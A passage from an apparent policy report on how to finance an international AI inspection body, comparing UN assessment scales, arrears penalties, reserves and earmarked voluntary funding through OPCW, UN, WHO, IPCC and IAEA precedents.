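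Longer budget periods seem to be politically possible even during a dispute. In November 2019, the OPCW's members split 106 to 19 over the budget, yet at the same session they agreed by consensus to move to two-year budgets (OPCW 2019; CBW Events). They kept a review of the second year, so the change reduced the number of full budget decisions, but members could still reopen the budget each year.

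### Protecting the money for inspections

A treaty could protect only the budget line for inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention's separate chapter for verification costs does this weakly, making transfers visible but setting no minimum. For 2026, members gave that chapter €33.2 million, about 40 per cent of the total and slightly less in cash terms than the year before. They approved 210 inspections of industrial sites for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025) points out that 241 a year was the established practice before the pandemic. The same statement praises the secretariat for keeping to zero nominal growth, although a frozen budget makes it harder to pay for inspections.

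The published number gave governments a specific target to defend. India urged the secretariat to carry out all 241 inspections in 2027, and the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* welcomed the return to that figure. A separate chapter without a target would have made the 31 missing inspections much harder to notice. However, a target can mislead if a one-day visit to a small office counts the same as a month of testing at a leading AI laboratory. An AI treaty body would do better to publish planned inspector-days and computing time along with the number of visits.

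A stronger version would guarantee a minimum amount. Suppose the example body spends $80 million of its $200 million on inspections and members may not reduce that sum. If they cut the total by 10 per cent, everything else falls from $120 million to $100 million, a loss of one sixth. That loss could still damage inspections, because inspectors need lawyers, secure computers and translators. The protected line should therefore include this essential support and rise with inflation. The head should be able to move money into it during an emergency but need the members' consent to take money out.

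Members could also require a larger majority to cut the budget than to continue it. Under an ordinary two-thirds rule, 34 of the example body's 100 members can block any budget, including one that only continues existing work. Under the alternative, 51 votes would be enough to continue last year's budget with an inflation adjustment, while a cut would need 67. The treaty would have to define a cut in real terms, because otherwise members could shrink the body by freezing its budget.

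This rule would protect existing inspections much better than new ones. The OPCW's attribution funding in 2018 was an addition to its budget, so opponents could have defended zero nominal growth as a continuation of the existing budget. An AI inspectorate will often need new tests for abilities that earlier models did not have. Unless new work also needs only a simple majority, the rule could preserve outdated inspections while members block the most important tests.

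Large payers also have good reason to dislike the rule. If 34 members each owe 0.01 per cent of the budget, they contribute $680,000 together, yet they could block a cut that all the other members wanted. Governments paying the remaining $199 million might think this unfair and withhold money instead. The treaty could require the blocking members to owe at least 10 per cent of the budget between them. It could also let a simple majority make a cut if the external auditor confirmed that the workload had fallen or that the body was wasting money. Members could then correct a badly run inspectorate, but a state angry about a report would first have to show that the inspections cost too much.

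## Assessed contributions and what happens when members do not pay

How much damage a member can do by withholding its contribution depends first on how the scale of assessment divides the bill.

### How the UN builds its scale

The UN General Assembly adopts a new scale of assessments every three years on the advice of its Committee on Contributions. The scale is meant to set each state's contribution according to its capacity to pay, and the current one covers 2025 to 2027.

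The committee starts with gross national income, the total income of a country's residents and companies, converted into dollars. It averages each country's share of world income over the last three years of data with its share over the last six, so a sudden boom or crisis changes its bill only gradually. At this stage, a hypothetical country with 1 per cent of world income would owe the example body $2 million a year.

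For countries below the World Bank's high-income line, the committee then subtracts one eighth of their external debt from their annual income, because it assumes they repay the debt over eight years. If the invented country's external debt equals 40 per cent of its annual income, the deduction is 5 per cent of income and its share falls to 0.95 per cent.

Countries whose income per person is below the world average then get a discount of 80 per cent of the gap. If the invented country's income per person is half the average, its share falls by 40 per cent, to 0.57 per cent, and it owes $1.14 million. Countries above the average make up the difference. GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* notes that China, with a very large economy but a modest income per person, has paid less in the past because of this discount.

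Finally, the scale requires every member to pay at least 0.001 per cent, which would be $2,000 in the example body. The least developed countries, a UN category of very poor states, pay at most 0.01 per cent each, and no state pays more than 22 per cent. Only the United States reaches this ceiling, since it has more than a quarter of world income, and the other members cover the resulting shortfall.

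The resulting shares are very uneven. The United States must pay 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, China 20 per cent and Japan, in third place, 6.9 per cent, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a Congressional Research Service report.

### Three ways to divide $200 million

The Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, lets each member choose a contribution class worth between half a unit and 50 units. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague uses the same units. *Financing of the Advisory Centre*, by the UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL), explains that the Court calculates a state's contribution by multiplying the number of units the state has chosen by the value of one unit, which is set in the Court's yearly budget. The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai has also chosen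 the Postal Union's model.

Other organisations base contributions on how much of the relevant activity each member does. Curl cites the International Maritime Organization, which uses the tonnage of a member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization, which uses a member's share of trade. An AI inspectorate could similarly use each member's computing capacity, since training and running the most capable models takes very large numbers of chips.

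The table divides the example body's $200 million in each of these ways. The first column assumes that the members cover the whole UN scale. The second assumes that 100 members choose a total of 800 units, so each unit costs $250,000. The four richest states listed choose 50 units each, India chooses 25, and the poorest members choose half a unit each. Governments have no agreed count of computing capacity by country, so the third column uses invented shares: 60 per cent for the United States, 15 for China, 4 for Japan, and 3 each for Britain and India.

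| Member | UN scale | Contribution classes | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $44 million | $12.5 million | $120 million |
| China | $40 million | $12.5 million | $30 million |
| Japan | $13.9 million | $12.5 million | $8 million |
| United Kingdom | $8 million | $12.5 million | $6 million |
| India | $2.2 million | $6.3 million | $6 million |
| One of the poorest members | $2,000 | $125,000 | Nothing |

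The UN scale favours countries that are poor or in debt, whatever they do with AI. It is the hardest of the three to manipulate, because a government that understated its national income would also mislead its own investors and lenders. States instead fight over the formula, because a slightly different discount for low incomes can save a large developing country millions, which other members then have to pay. The scale also reacts slowly, so a country that became a centre of AI development in 2026 would pay hardly any more until its national income had grown for several years.

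Classes are simple, and they keep any one member from dominating. The United States and China would together pay 12.5 per cent of the example budget instead of 42. But members who can choose their own class have a reason to choose a low one. If the United States dropped from 50 units to 25, its bill would fall by about $6 million and everyone else's would rise by 3 per cent. The arbitration court seems to have had some trouble with this, because since 2022 it has encouraged members to pay at least what the UN scale would charge them. Classes are also hard on poor countries. When states met in Paris in December 2025 to plan a small centre that would advise governments on investment disputes, some liked fixed units because a government would know its bill before joining. Others objected that units put a heavier burden on developing countries, and the meeting leaned towards using the UN scale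 with ceilings, according to UNCITRAL's *Summary of the third meeting on the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026).

Charging by computing capacity is appealing because the countries that create most of the work pay for most of it. Curl argues for this type of formula because it ties what a member pays to what it gains from the organisation. At CERN, for example, a formula based on staff numbers would charge Italy more than Germany, although Germany has the larger economy. The argument is weaker for an inspectorate, because a state with many laboratories gets many inspections and may not see them as a benefit.

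Capacity is also easy to move or hide. Shipowners have long registered their vessels in Panama and Liberia, so those countries are among the maritime organisation's largest contributors even though most of the owners live elsewhere. If American companies moved a tenth of their domestic capacity to data centres in the Gulf, the American bill would fall by $12 million even though the same companies controlled the chips. Charging by ownership would prevent that, but companies could then rent capacity through subsidiaries or partners. Governments would probably refuse to declare military computing. It would be better for a separate statistical office to count the chips than for the inspectors to do it, because every upward revision would increase a state's bill and the state could accuse the inspectors of looking for money.

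The computing formula also makes the body heavily dependent on its largest payer. If the United States withheld its contribution, the example body would lose $120 million under this formula, compared with $44 million under the UN scale and $12.5 million under the class system. So although the computing formula is the fairest for an inspectorate, it may also pose the greatest risk to its independence.

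### Payers with the laboratories

Even the UN scale would leave the example body heavily dependent on the two states with most of the leading AI developers. In GZERO Media, Raphaël Viana David of the International Service for Human Rights, a non-governmental organisation, describes "major donor syndrome", in which the biggest contributors expect the organisation to reflect their priorities. His research found cases of China and Russia blocking or cutting money for UN investigations of human rights abuses. Russia pays a fairly small share, so the concentration of contributions does not fully explain these cases. Brett Schaefer, who sat on the Committee on Contributions from 2019 to 2021, told GZERO Media that it isn't unreasonable for the two largest payers to want more control.

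One remedy is to lower the ceiling on any one member's share of the budget. Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested this for the UN in 1985 so that it would depend less on a single member. With a ceiling of 10 per cent, the United States and China would each pay the example body $20 million. If one of them withheld everything, the gap would be $20 million instead of $44 million, and a frugal executive head could keep the body running for some time.

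However, the other members would have to cover the missing $44 million, which would raise their combined bill by 38 per cent, from $116 million to $160 million. Japan would pay $19.1 million instead of $13.9 million, and Britain $11 million instead of $8 million. Governments with no leading laboratories might well ask why they should pay more so that the two countries with the most can pay less.

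In a small organisation, a ceiling on contributions can make members with very different UN rates pay the same amount. UNCITRAL calculated contributions for an advisory centre with 20 members. On the UN scale alone, France and three other developed countries would pay almost 83 per cent of the budget. A 10 per cent ceiling would cut their combined share to 40 per cent, but it would also raise five middle-sized payers to the ceiling. Countries with a UN rate of half a per cent would then pay as much as France, whose rate is nearly eight times higher.

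A lower ceiling therefore helps against one hostile payer only if the body has many other members that can afford the difference and are not allies who follow that payer's lead. An AI body that opened without the six large states that did not sign the September 2026 appeal would have less room to lower its ceiling, because the remaining members would already owe about 2.4 times their normal UN share before any ceiling applied.

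### The duty to pay and the loss of a vote

Article 17 of the UN Charter requires members to pay the organisation's expenses in shares set by the General Assembly. An Indian diplomat told the Assembly's budget committee in October 2026 that "full, timely and unconditional payment" is every member's obligation under the Charter, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Few governments would dispute this in principle, but no authority can force a member to pay, and a national parliament that refuses to release the money faces no penalty itself.

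In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that UN peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East was an expense that members had to share. The Soviet Union, France and several other states still refused to pay for some or all of it. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly avoided a confrontation by holding most of a session without formal votes. In 1965 the United States stopped pressing for the penalty and reserved the right to make its own exceptions to the duty to pay.

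Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can waive this penalty if circumstances beyond the member's control prevented it from paying, and it has done so repeatedly for very poor states such as Comoros and Somalia.

Under the two-year limit, a state that is able but unwilling to pay in full can owe almost two years of contributions indefinitely, as long as it pays roughly one year's bill each year. In September 2026 the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget, a little less than its share for the year. A UN spokesperson said this removed the risk that it would lose its vote in 2027, although it still owed $1.312 billion to that budget (Reuters report, carried in UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*).

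The timing of that payment suggests that the penalty has some force, though perhaps not much. Washington gave no reason for paying when Reuters asked in August, and an American official had said that any payments would depend on further UN reform. *Should the US keep paying billions to the United Nations?*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, argues that the country should not spend billions to preserve a single vote. That argument is hard to rebut on a narrow view of American interests, because a permanent member of the Security Council keeps its veto whatever it owes and has only one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly.

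### The UN runs short of cash

The UN finished 2024 with $760 million in unpaid contributions to its regular budget. By 1 December 2025, members owed $1.586 billion, and only 145 of the 193 had paid that year's bill in full, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). China had paid on 29 October, but the United States and Russia had not paid what they owed.

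The secretariat covered the gap from its reserves. By October 2025 it had borrowed all the money in its working capital fund and expected to start drawing on a second reserve, the Special Account, that month. Its head of management told the United Nations budget committee that after that it would have only the surplus cash of closed international tribunals.

The Assembly then adopted a 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent below the previous one, and the UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January. But *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that cuts address spending but not income. If the example body reduced its budget by 7 per cent to $186 million, the 22 per cent payer would owe $41 million instead of $44 million. If that state still paid nothing, the body would still lack 22 per cent of its income.

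In July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget had no cash beyond August. He hoped to save September's meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", as The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026) reported. China then paid $641.4 million on 1 September, and the United States paid $725 million later that month.

These two payments got the UN through the autumn but didn't end the crisis. At the end of September, members still owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier. The United States owed about nine tenths of the total. Including peacekeeping, its arrears were $4.26 billion, according to Legis1, though the US government says it owes much less than the UN claims. The Secretary-General has proposed another small cut for 2027, but Global Issues' *'Need for UN has never been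 greater,' UN chief says* (2026) reported that efficiency savings would not be enough to solve the cash problem.

### Why the United States withholds

The American arrears have several causes, with different implications for an AI body. Part of the peacekeeping debt comes from a 1994 law in which Congress capped US payments at 25 per cent of peacekeeping costs. The UN now charges the United States 26.15 per cent, so the debt grows every year even if relations are good. The same could happen to an AI inspectorate if a parliament capped its country's contributions below the share set by the treaty.

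Members sometimes openly withhold payment as a bargaining tool. In April 2026, the United States told the UN that it would not release the billions it owed unless the organisation cut its costs and acted against Chinese influence, according to GZERO Media. China's UN mission replied that the largest contributor's unpaid bill was the root cause of the crisis.

A much smaller part is aimed at particular activities. The United States has withheld about $153.4 million in what it calls "policy-based withholdings", according to *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This includes $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council, which Washington accuses of bias against Israel, and money for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. In the current crisis, these sums come closest to a payer punishing an unwelcome finding. They are under 4 per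 cent of the total American debt, so it would be wrong to describe the whole crisis as retaliation. But they show that a government can subtract the cost of work it dislikes from its assessed contribution, even though the treaty gives it no such choice. A state that pays 22 per cent of the example body's budget could withhold $17.6 million, its share of the $80 million for inspections.

The United States has also left the World Health Organization and, according to Legis1, is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies. A state that leaves stops owing new contributions, so the organisation can't record the lost income as arrears.

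### A 22 per cent payer withholds

Suppose that in November 2030 the example body's inspectors publish a harsh report on a laboratory in a state that owes 22 per cent of the budget. From January 2031 the state pays nothing, which leaves a gap of $44 million a year. The other members pay on time in equal monthly instalments. The body spends $16.7 million a month and receives $13 million. Its $30 million working capital fund covers the difference for about eight months, until early September.

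By the end of December the body must save another $14 million, or 21 per cent of its planned spending for September to December. Dismissing staff would save little by then, because most have contracts with notice periods. The head would therefore have to cancel more than half of the $26.7 million planned for computing, premises, travel and other costs. Inspectors would keep their salaries but might have no computers to run tests on and no money to travel to the laboratories.

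The reserve is empty from the first day of 2032, and the $44 million gap equals the cost of 176 of the body's 480 posts. If the treaty copied Article 19, the state would not lose its vote until 1 January 2033, about 16 months after the reserve ran out. In the meantime it would help decide the next two budgets. It could also keep its vote for another year by paying $1 million in December 2032.

The assumption that everyone else pays on time is optimistic, since only 55 UN members paid their 2026 contributions in full within the 30 days allowed. If a second state, owing 20 per cent, also withheld its payment until late in the year, the example body's reserve would run out in early May.

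In November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). An outside expert quoted by Reuters said that by October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution (The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The unpaid €13.6 million would be about two thirds of the gap. The OPCW had used up its €8 million reserve and planned to pause operations in December, which could delay the destruction of chemical weapons found in Syria.

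The OPCW's Director-General warned in the *Statement at the 56th Session of the Advisory Body* (2024) that the full reserve could sustain operations for less than two months, and in November 2025 its members noted the organisation's reliance on the fund. Nothing suggests that the United States is punishing the inspectors for a finding, and it has backed their most disputed work for years. An inspectorate can evidently lose its largest payer because of a general change in that country's foreign policy, and laboratories or chemical stores then go uninspected, just as they would after a punitive cut.

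### Reserves, early bills and loans

A larger reserve is the most direct protection. To last until an Article 19 penalty took effect, the example body would need $88 million, $58 million more than it has. Collecting the difference over five years would add $11.6 million a year, or almost 6 per cent, to the members' bills. Finance ministries dislike contributing money that will sit in a bank, and members would be tempted to spend a reserve of that size on something else. In the *57th Session of the Advisory Body on Administrative and Financial Matters (ABAF)* (2024), the OPCW's secretariat proposed the less demanding method of leaving the interest on the fund in the fund. At 3 per cent, this would add only $900,000 to a $30 million reserve in its first year, so it would take decades to close the gap.

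A reserve works best when members pay late, because the head can refill it once the money arrives. If a member never pays, the money drawn from the reserve is gone, and the other members must either replace it or accept a smaller body.

The treaty also has to deal with unspent money, because the UN's old rule on it made the UN's crisis worse. For about 75 years the UN had to return unspent budget funds to its members as credits, even to members in arrears. Under such a rule, if the example body received only $156 million and cut its spending to match, the $44 million it never received would count as unspent. The body would then owe its members $44 million in credits, including $9.7 million to the state that had paid nothing. The other members would subtract the remaining $34.3 million from their next bills. If the same state withheld again, the body's income would fall to about $122 million.

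The UN was due to return $420 million, about 13 per cent of its regular budget, in January 2027 under a rule that made it return unspent money even if it had never received it. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly suspended the rule for a four-year trial, during which the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) called the old rule "Kafkaesque". In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), Ramanathan welcomed the change but compared the UN to a boat that still needed repairs and could now reach the coast to get them. An AI treaty could include the new rule from the start at no cost to anybody.

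Early billing gives a body time to plan for a shortfall, though it produces no money. If the example body sent its 2031 bills in the summer of 2030 and required payment by October, the head would know three months before the year began that $44 million was missing, and could delay hiring and renegotiate computing contracts. UNCITRAL's planners also considered letting members of the advisory centre pay for five or ten years at once, or deposit any sum they liked and have the centre deduct their yearly contribution from the deposit and its interest. A state that had deposited $220 million with the example body could not withhold its contribution to punish the body for a report during the next five years. But the states one would most want to bind are the least likely to agree. Many parliaments approve money year by year, and a government that expected to be inspected would have good reason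 to keep the freedom to decide each year.

Borrowing can fill a short gap. A one-year loan of $14 million at 5 per cent would cost the example body $700,000 in interest, far less than the damage from cancelling half its tests. But a bank would want to know who repays the loan if the debtor state never does, so the other members would need to agree in advance to repay it. The UN tried this in the 1960s, when it sold bonds to pay for peacekeeping that some members refused to fund, then repaid the bonds through the regular budget. Several of those states objected to paying their share of the repayments.

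### Penalties and payment plans

Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) urges members to look for new ways to hold states accountable when they default on their UN contributions. Curl suggests that an AI organisation might suspend a defaulting member's access to scientific reports, political meetings, model evaluations, emergency assistance or computing power. The International Telecommunication Union already stops technical assistance to members that don't pay, and UNCITRAL's draft statute would let the advisory centre's governing committee limit a defaulter's rights.

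Some of these penalties would backfire if an inspectorate used them. A state that refuses to pay may want its models left unevaluated, so stopping the evaluations could reward it. Withholding an emergency warning about a dangerous model could harm people in every country. Technical help and free computing are safer to suspend, but doing so would mostly affect poor countries and have little effect on the two states with the most laboratories.

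A treaty could instead suspend privileges that a powerful state values and the inspectors do not need, such as its seat on the governing council, its vote on the budget and its nationals' eligibility for senior posts. Losing a council seat would matter much more to a large state than losing one vote in a plenary, especially under rules like the Seabed Authority's, where a single committee member can block the budget. The suspension should also begin sooner than under Article 19. If it took effect once a state owed six months of contributions, the example body would still have about $8 million in reserve.

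Restricting market access could put more pressure on members to pay. If members allowed only certified models to be sold in their countries, the body could stop issuing certificates to companies from a defaulting state while continuing to inspect them. Those companies would then press their own government to pay. However, they would be penalized for a decision they had not made, and their government might retaliate against the other members' exports. This approach therefore seems realistic only if the members together form a market too large to give up.

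Curl would pair penalties with flexibility for members that cannot pay. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between supporting its own research institutes and paying its CERN membership fees. CERN negotiated a temporary suspension of the fees, and Greece kept both its institutes and its membership. An organisation needs spare money to offer this kind of relief. For the example body, excusing a member with a 0.5 per cent share for two years would cost $2 million, which the reserve could easily cover.

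The same offer to a member assessed at 22 per cent would cost $88 million and would legalise the withholding. The treaty would therefore need a test of hardship that an angry but solvent government could not pass, such as a deep recession or an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund. It could also limit payment plans to members with small shares. It is usually clear whether a member is unable to pay or unwilling to. In May 2026, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77, told the United Nations budget committee that one state accounted for a disproportionate share of the unpaid contributions "despite having the capacity to pay".

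Penalties also have an upper limit, because a state can respond by leaving. A treaty could require two years' notice and continued payment until the exit took effect, which in principle would give the example body $88 million and time to revise its scale of contributions. But a government that had already stopped paying might not make these payments either. The remaining members would then have to decide whether to cover its share, which would raise each of their contributions by 28 per cent if the budget stayed at $200 million a year.

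## Voluntary and earmarked contributions from governments

An organisation whose members underpay can ask willing members for voluntary contributions. These need no scale of assessment and often no vote, because the donor usually makes a separate agreement with the secretariat. Suppose the example body's members adopt a $200 million budget and reject a $10 million programme to test how well AI models can manipulate voters. A government that wanted the programme can offer the $10 million itself. If the executive head has the authority to accept the gift, the programme goes ahead despite the vote.

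Staffing then comes to depend on the grants. The head might hire 20 testers for $5 million a year on contracts that end with the grant, and as the end approaches will want it renewed to avoid dismissing them. Donors also expect reports. WHO prepared 2,301 interim and 699 final reports for individual donors in 2016, according to figures that Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024) cite. In *The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation*, Ihl, Singh and colleagues (2025) review earlier research and find that donors often don't cover such administrative costs in full, so organisations make up the difference from their general funds. If administration cost the example body 15 per cent of each grant and donors paid only 7 per cent, $50 million in grants would take $4 million from the regular budget, enough for ten inspections.

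Some donors do more than choose which project their money funds. *Funding Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2021) describes states that tried to stop WHO from using their money in countries they had sanctioned, or wanted it to hire their nationals for the work. An AI inspectorate that accepted such a hiring condition could have a donor's citizens testing the models of that donor's main rival.

### Three kinds of gift

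Donors can restrict a gift by topic, place, part of the organisation or project. The table shows what $10 million might buy under different terms.

| Type of gift | Offer to the example body | What the donor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unearmarked | $10 million for any approved work | Only the amount and the timing |
| Loosely earmarked | $10 million for tests of cyberattack abilities | The field, while the head chooses the models and methods |
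| Single project | $10 million for 25 inspections in one named country | Who gets inspected |

Money earmarked for a single project is the most dangerous kind for an inspectorate, because it can bias the overall findings even if every inspection is honest. Suppose the body carries out 40 inspections a year in each of two rival states. If one state pays for 25 more inspections in the other, the inspectors will probably find more faults there, simply because they looked more often.

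Unearmarked gifts avoid this problem but are rare. WHO created a category for them around 2004, and in 2016–2017 they made up only 4 per cent of its voluntary income, according to Daugirdas. Campaigns to loosen earmarking have had little success. UN members called for more flexible money in a 2018 Funding Compact, but the unearmarked share of voluntary funding has since fallen, according to Columbia SIPA's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*.

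### Why governments earmark

Bayram and Graham's *Financing the United Nations* found that states are more likely to choose voluntary over mandatory contributions when they disagree with the governing coalition about what an organisation should do or can afford. The evidence came from two experiments and a case study of American funding. Earmarking therefore appeals most to governments that expect to lose the budget vote, including large contributors that have only one vote each.

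In *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, Graham traces the rules of the UN's economic development institutions over time and argues that states with favourable views of the UN had reason to introduce flexible funding, because they wanted the UN to do more. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that hostile states invented the practice to weaken the UN. A historical case study can show who had a motive, but not how much the rules changed later contributions.

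Once a body accepts earmarked contributions, a large payer can use them to gain control without spending more. E-International Relations describes donors that increase their earmarked contributions while holding core budgets at zero growth. If a freeze cost the example body almost $6 million in purchasing power, the government that demanded the freeze could give $6 million for a project it chose. The body would be about as large as before, but that government would control how the $6 million was spent.

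### How WHO came to depend on donors

When WHO began in 1948, assessed contributions were its only income, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. Its constitution lets it accept gifts if their conditions suit its objectives and policies. Members were reluctant to raise their assessments, and by 2020–2021 assessed contributions covered only 16 per cent of the approved programme budget.

In 2012 the WHO Director-General, Margaret Chan, complained that voluntary money "shapes the agenda beyond the control of Member States". Until then, the World Health Assembly had approved only the part of the budget funded by assessed contributions. From 2013 it approved the whole budget and set ceilings on voluntary money, overall and for each of six categories of work. A ceiling can stop a popular programme from outgrowing the members' plan, but it cannot make anyone pay for an unpopular one. The Assembly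 did, however, give the Director-General more freedom to use assessed money for programmes that donors neglected.

In 2022, WHO members agreed to raise assessed contributions to half of the core budget by 2030–2031. They approved a 20 per cent increase for 2024–2025 and another for 2026–2027 (WHO, 2025). But the United States, WHO's largest donor, said in January 2025 that it would leave, and its exit took effect a year later. WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

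Even this smaller budget was not fully funded. By May 2025 WHO had secured $2.6 billion, or 60 per cent of it (Chakamba, 2025, *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*). eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* put the remaining gap at $1.7 billion. WHO began 2025 with 9,401 staff and then lost 2,371 of them, about a quarter, through layoffs and departures. It also cut its headquarters departments from 76 to 34 (林, 2026, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk).

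The assessed share is rising partly because the budget has shrunk. Chakamba reported that the second increase would add about $180 million over two years. If that is a fifth of the previous assessments, members now owe roughly $1.08 billion, or 26 per cent of the $4.2 billion budget. The same sum would have been 20 per cent of the original $5.3 billion budget.

Reaching half would still require almost twice as much. CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* reports that Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and a candidate to lead WHO, supports a share above 50 per cent and said it would cost each country tens of thousands of dollars. That estimate seems far too low, since an extra $1 billion every two years would average more than $2.5 million a year for each of WHO's roughly 190 members.

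Other governments have not replaced the lost American funding with voluntary contributions. China is now the largest assessed contributor, but its voluntary contributions stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised $500 million over five years. 林 reported that, seventeen months later, nobody had found a record of any payment.

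### Did donor dependence delay the COVID-19 alarm?

Curl reports that some observers thought WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus a global health emergency because it feared upsetting China and losing the country's voluntary contributions. There is some evidence of a delay. WHO's committee of outside experts was divided when it first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General declared the emergency on 30 January. An independent review panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting.

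The evidence that fear of losing money caused this delay is weak. China gave WHO only about $10 million in voluntary contributions in 2018 and 2019 combined, well under 1 per cent of WHO's income, while the United States gave hundreds of millions. If WHO had been afraid of losing its biggest donors, it would have worried much more about the United States than China. It might have hoped for larger Chinese contributions later, but that is speculation.

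WHO also needed China's permission to enter the country and relied on its government for data. These mattered more at the time, and a public rebuke might have led China to withhold both.

A broader version of the claim is more plausible. WHO rarely criticises any member in public, and Daugirdas suggests that its dependence on voluntary money may help explain this. Since 2005 its Directors-General have had to report on whether states follow the international rules on disease outbreaks, but their reports do not name the states that break them. WHO made an exception in 2003, when its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, criticised China's secrecy about SARS. She was in the final months of her term and would not have to ask governments for money much longer.

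Much better evidence that voluntary funding can change a finding comes from the UN. In 2016 the UN listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among parties to armed conflicts that commit grave violations against children. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut funding for counterterrorism and humanitarian programmes, and the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, removed the coalition from the list. Ban said publicly that children in Palestine, South Sudan, Syria and elsewhere would have suffered if countries had withdrawn their money. A secure budget for the people who wrote the list would not have removed the pressure on Ban, because the threat was to other programmes.

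Dependence on donors does not always silence an organisation, however. The UN human rights office got 63 per cent of its $179 million budget from voluntary contributions in 2019, yet it often criticises member states. In 2018 it condemned US immigration policy. The office may differ from WHO partly because criticism is its main job and its heads would lose credibility if they avoided it.

### The climate panel and the Nuclear Security Fund

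An international body can operate for decades on voluntary funding, as the IPCC has. Governments and a few UN organisations pay into its trust fund, but most of its 195 member governments pay nothing in a given year. In 2017 the United States, until then the largest contributor at about $2 million a year, stopped paying, and France and other European governments made up the loss.

The panel can survive this way because it is cheap. It does not pay its authors, so the universities, research institutes and governments that employ them bear much of the real cost. States also have little reason to retaliate against the panel, since it reviews published science and does not inspect individual countries. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, so they can object more directly than by cutting funding. A scientific panel on AI could copy this arrangement if it found enough experts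 without ties to AI companies. The arrangement would not work for an inspectorate, because replacing its largest payer might cost $44 million a year instead of $2 million, and its findings would name particular laboratories.

The IAEA pays for most of its safeguards inspections with assessed contributions, while voluntary contributions have paid for most of its work on nuclear security. These voluntary contributions go to the Nuclear Security Fund, which the agency created in 2002, within months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, to help states protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. If a large donor left the fund, the agency might have to cancel training for border guards, but it would still have a regular budget for its inspectors.

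This arrangement has made the security work less dependable than inspections. Some developing countries have resisted moving more of it into the regular budget, where it would compete with the technical help they want. An AI body could set up a similar fund to help governments prevent the theft of models from computing centres. Its members would have to accept that this help might shrink suddenly, even if the risk of theft had not fallen.

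### What studies of earmarking have measured

The largest comparison concerns development projects, such as schools and water systems. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, examined 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. They counted a project as earmarked if earmarked money paid for any part of it, and adjusted for its country, sector and year of approval. Evaluators had rated how well the organisations designed and supervised the projects, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale of 1 to 6.

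Earmarked projects scored about 0.06 points lower, a small difference equivalent to lowering the scores of six projects in every hundred by one point. When the institutions were analysed separately, the difference was statistically significant only for the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The effect on costs was larger. The World Bank spent about 1.5 times as much each year supervising an earmarked project as it did supervising a comparable one without earmarked money.

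Donors might choose weaker projects, which would make earmarking look worse than it is. To account for this, the researchers used how common earmarking was among loans of the same type that year to predict whether a project was earmarked. This method gave a gap in ratings about seven times larger. It also implied supervision costs about twenty times higher, but that estimate was very imprecise and is hard to believe. The study is therefore better evidence that earmarking adds work than of how much. It did not find that earmarked projects did worse at achieving their objectives.

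Reinsberg and Siauwijaya compared whole organisations, using 64 assessments of 32 organisations from 2009 to 2021 by MOPAN, a network of donor governments. Their main calculations included the 46 assessments with enough data. An earmarked share 30 percentage points higher was associated with a planning and management score 0.397 points lower (plausible range 0.13 to 0.66), which is over a third of a standard deviation. They found no link between earmarking and organisations' results.

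Badly managed organisations might attract earmarking because donors don't trust them with general funds. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya think this less likely, because organisations need flexible money to reform and donors often leave the worst ones. They also estimated the effect of earmarking using competition among organisations for donors' money. Most versions gave similar results, but the effect was not statistically significant in the version with all their control variables.

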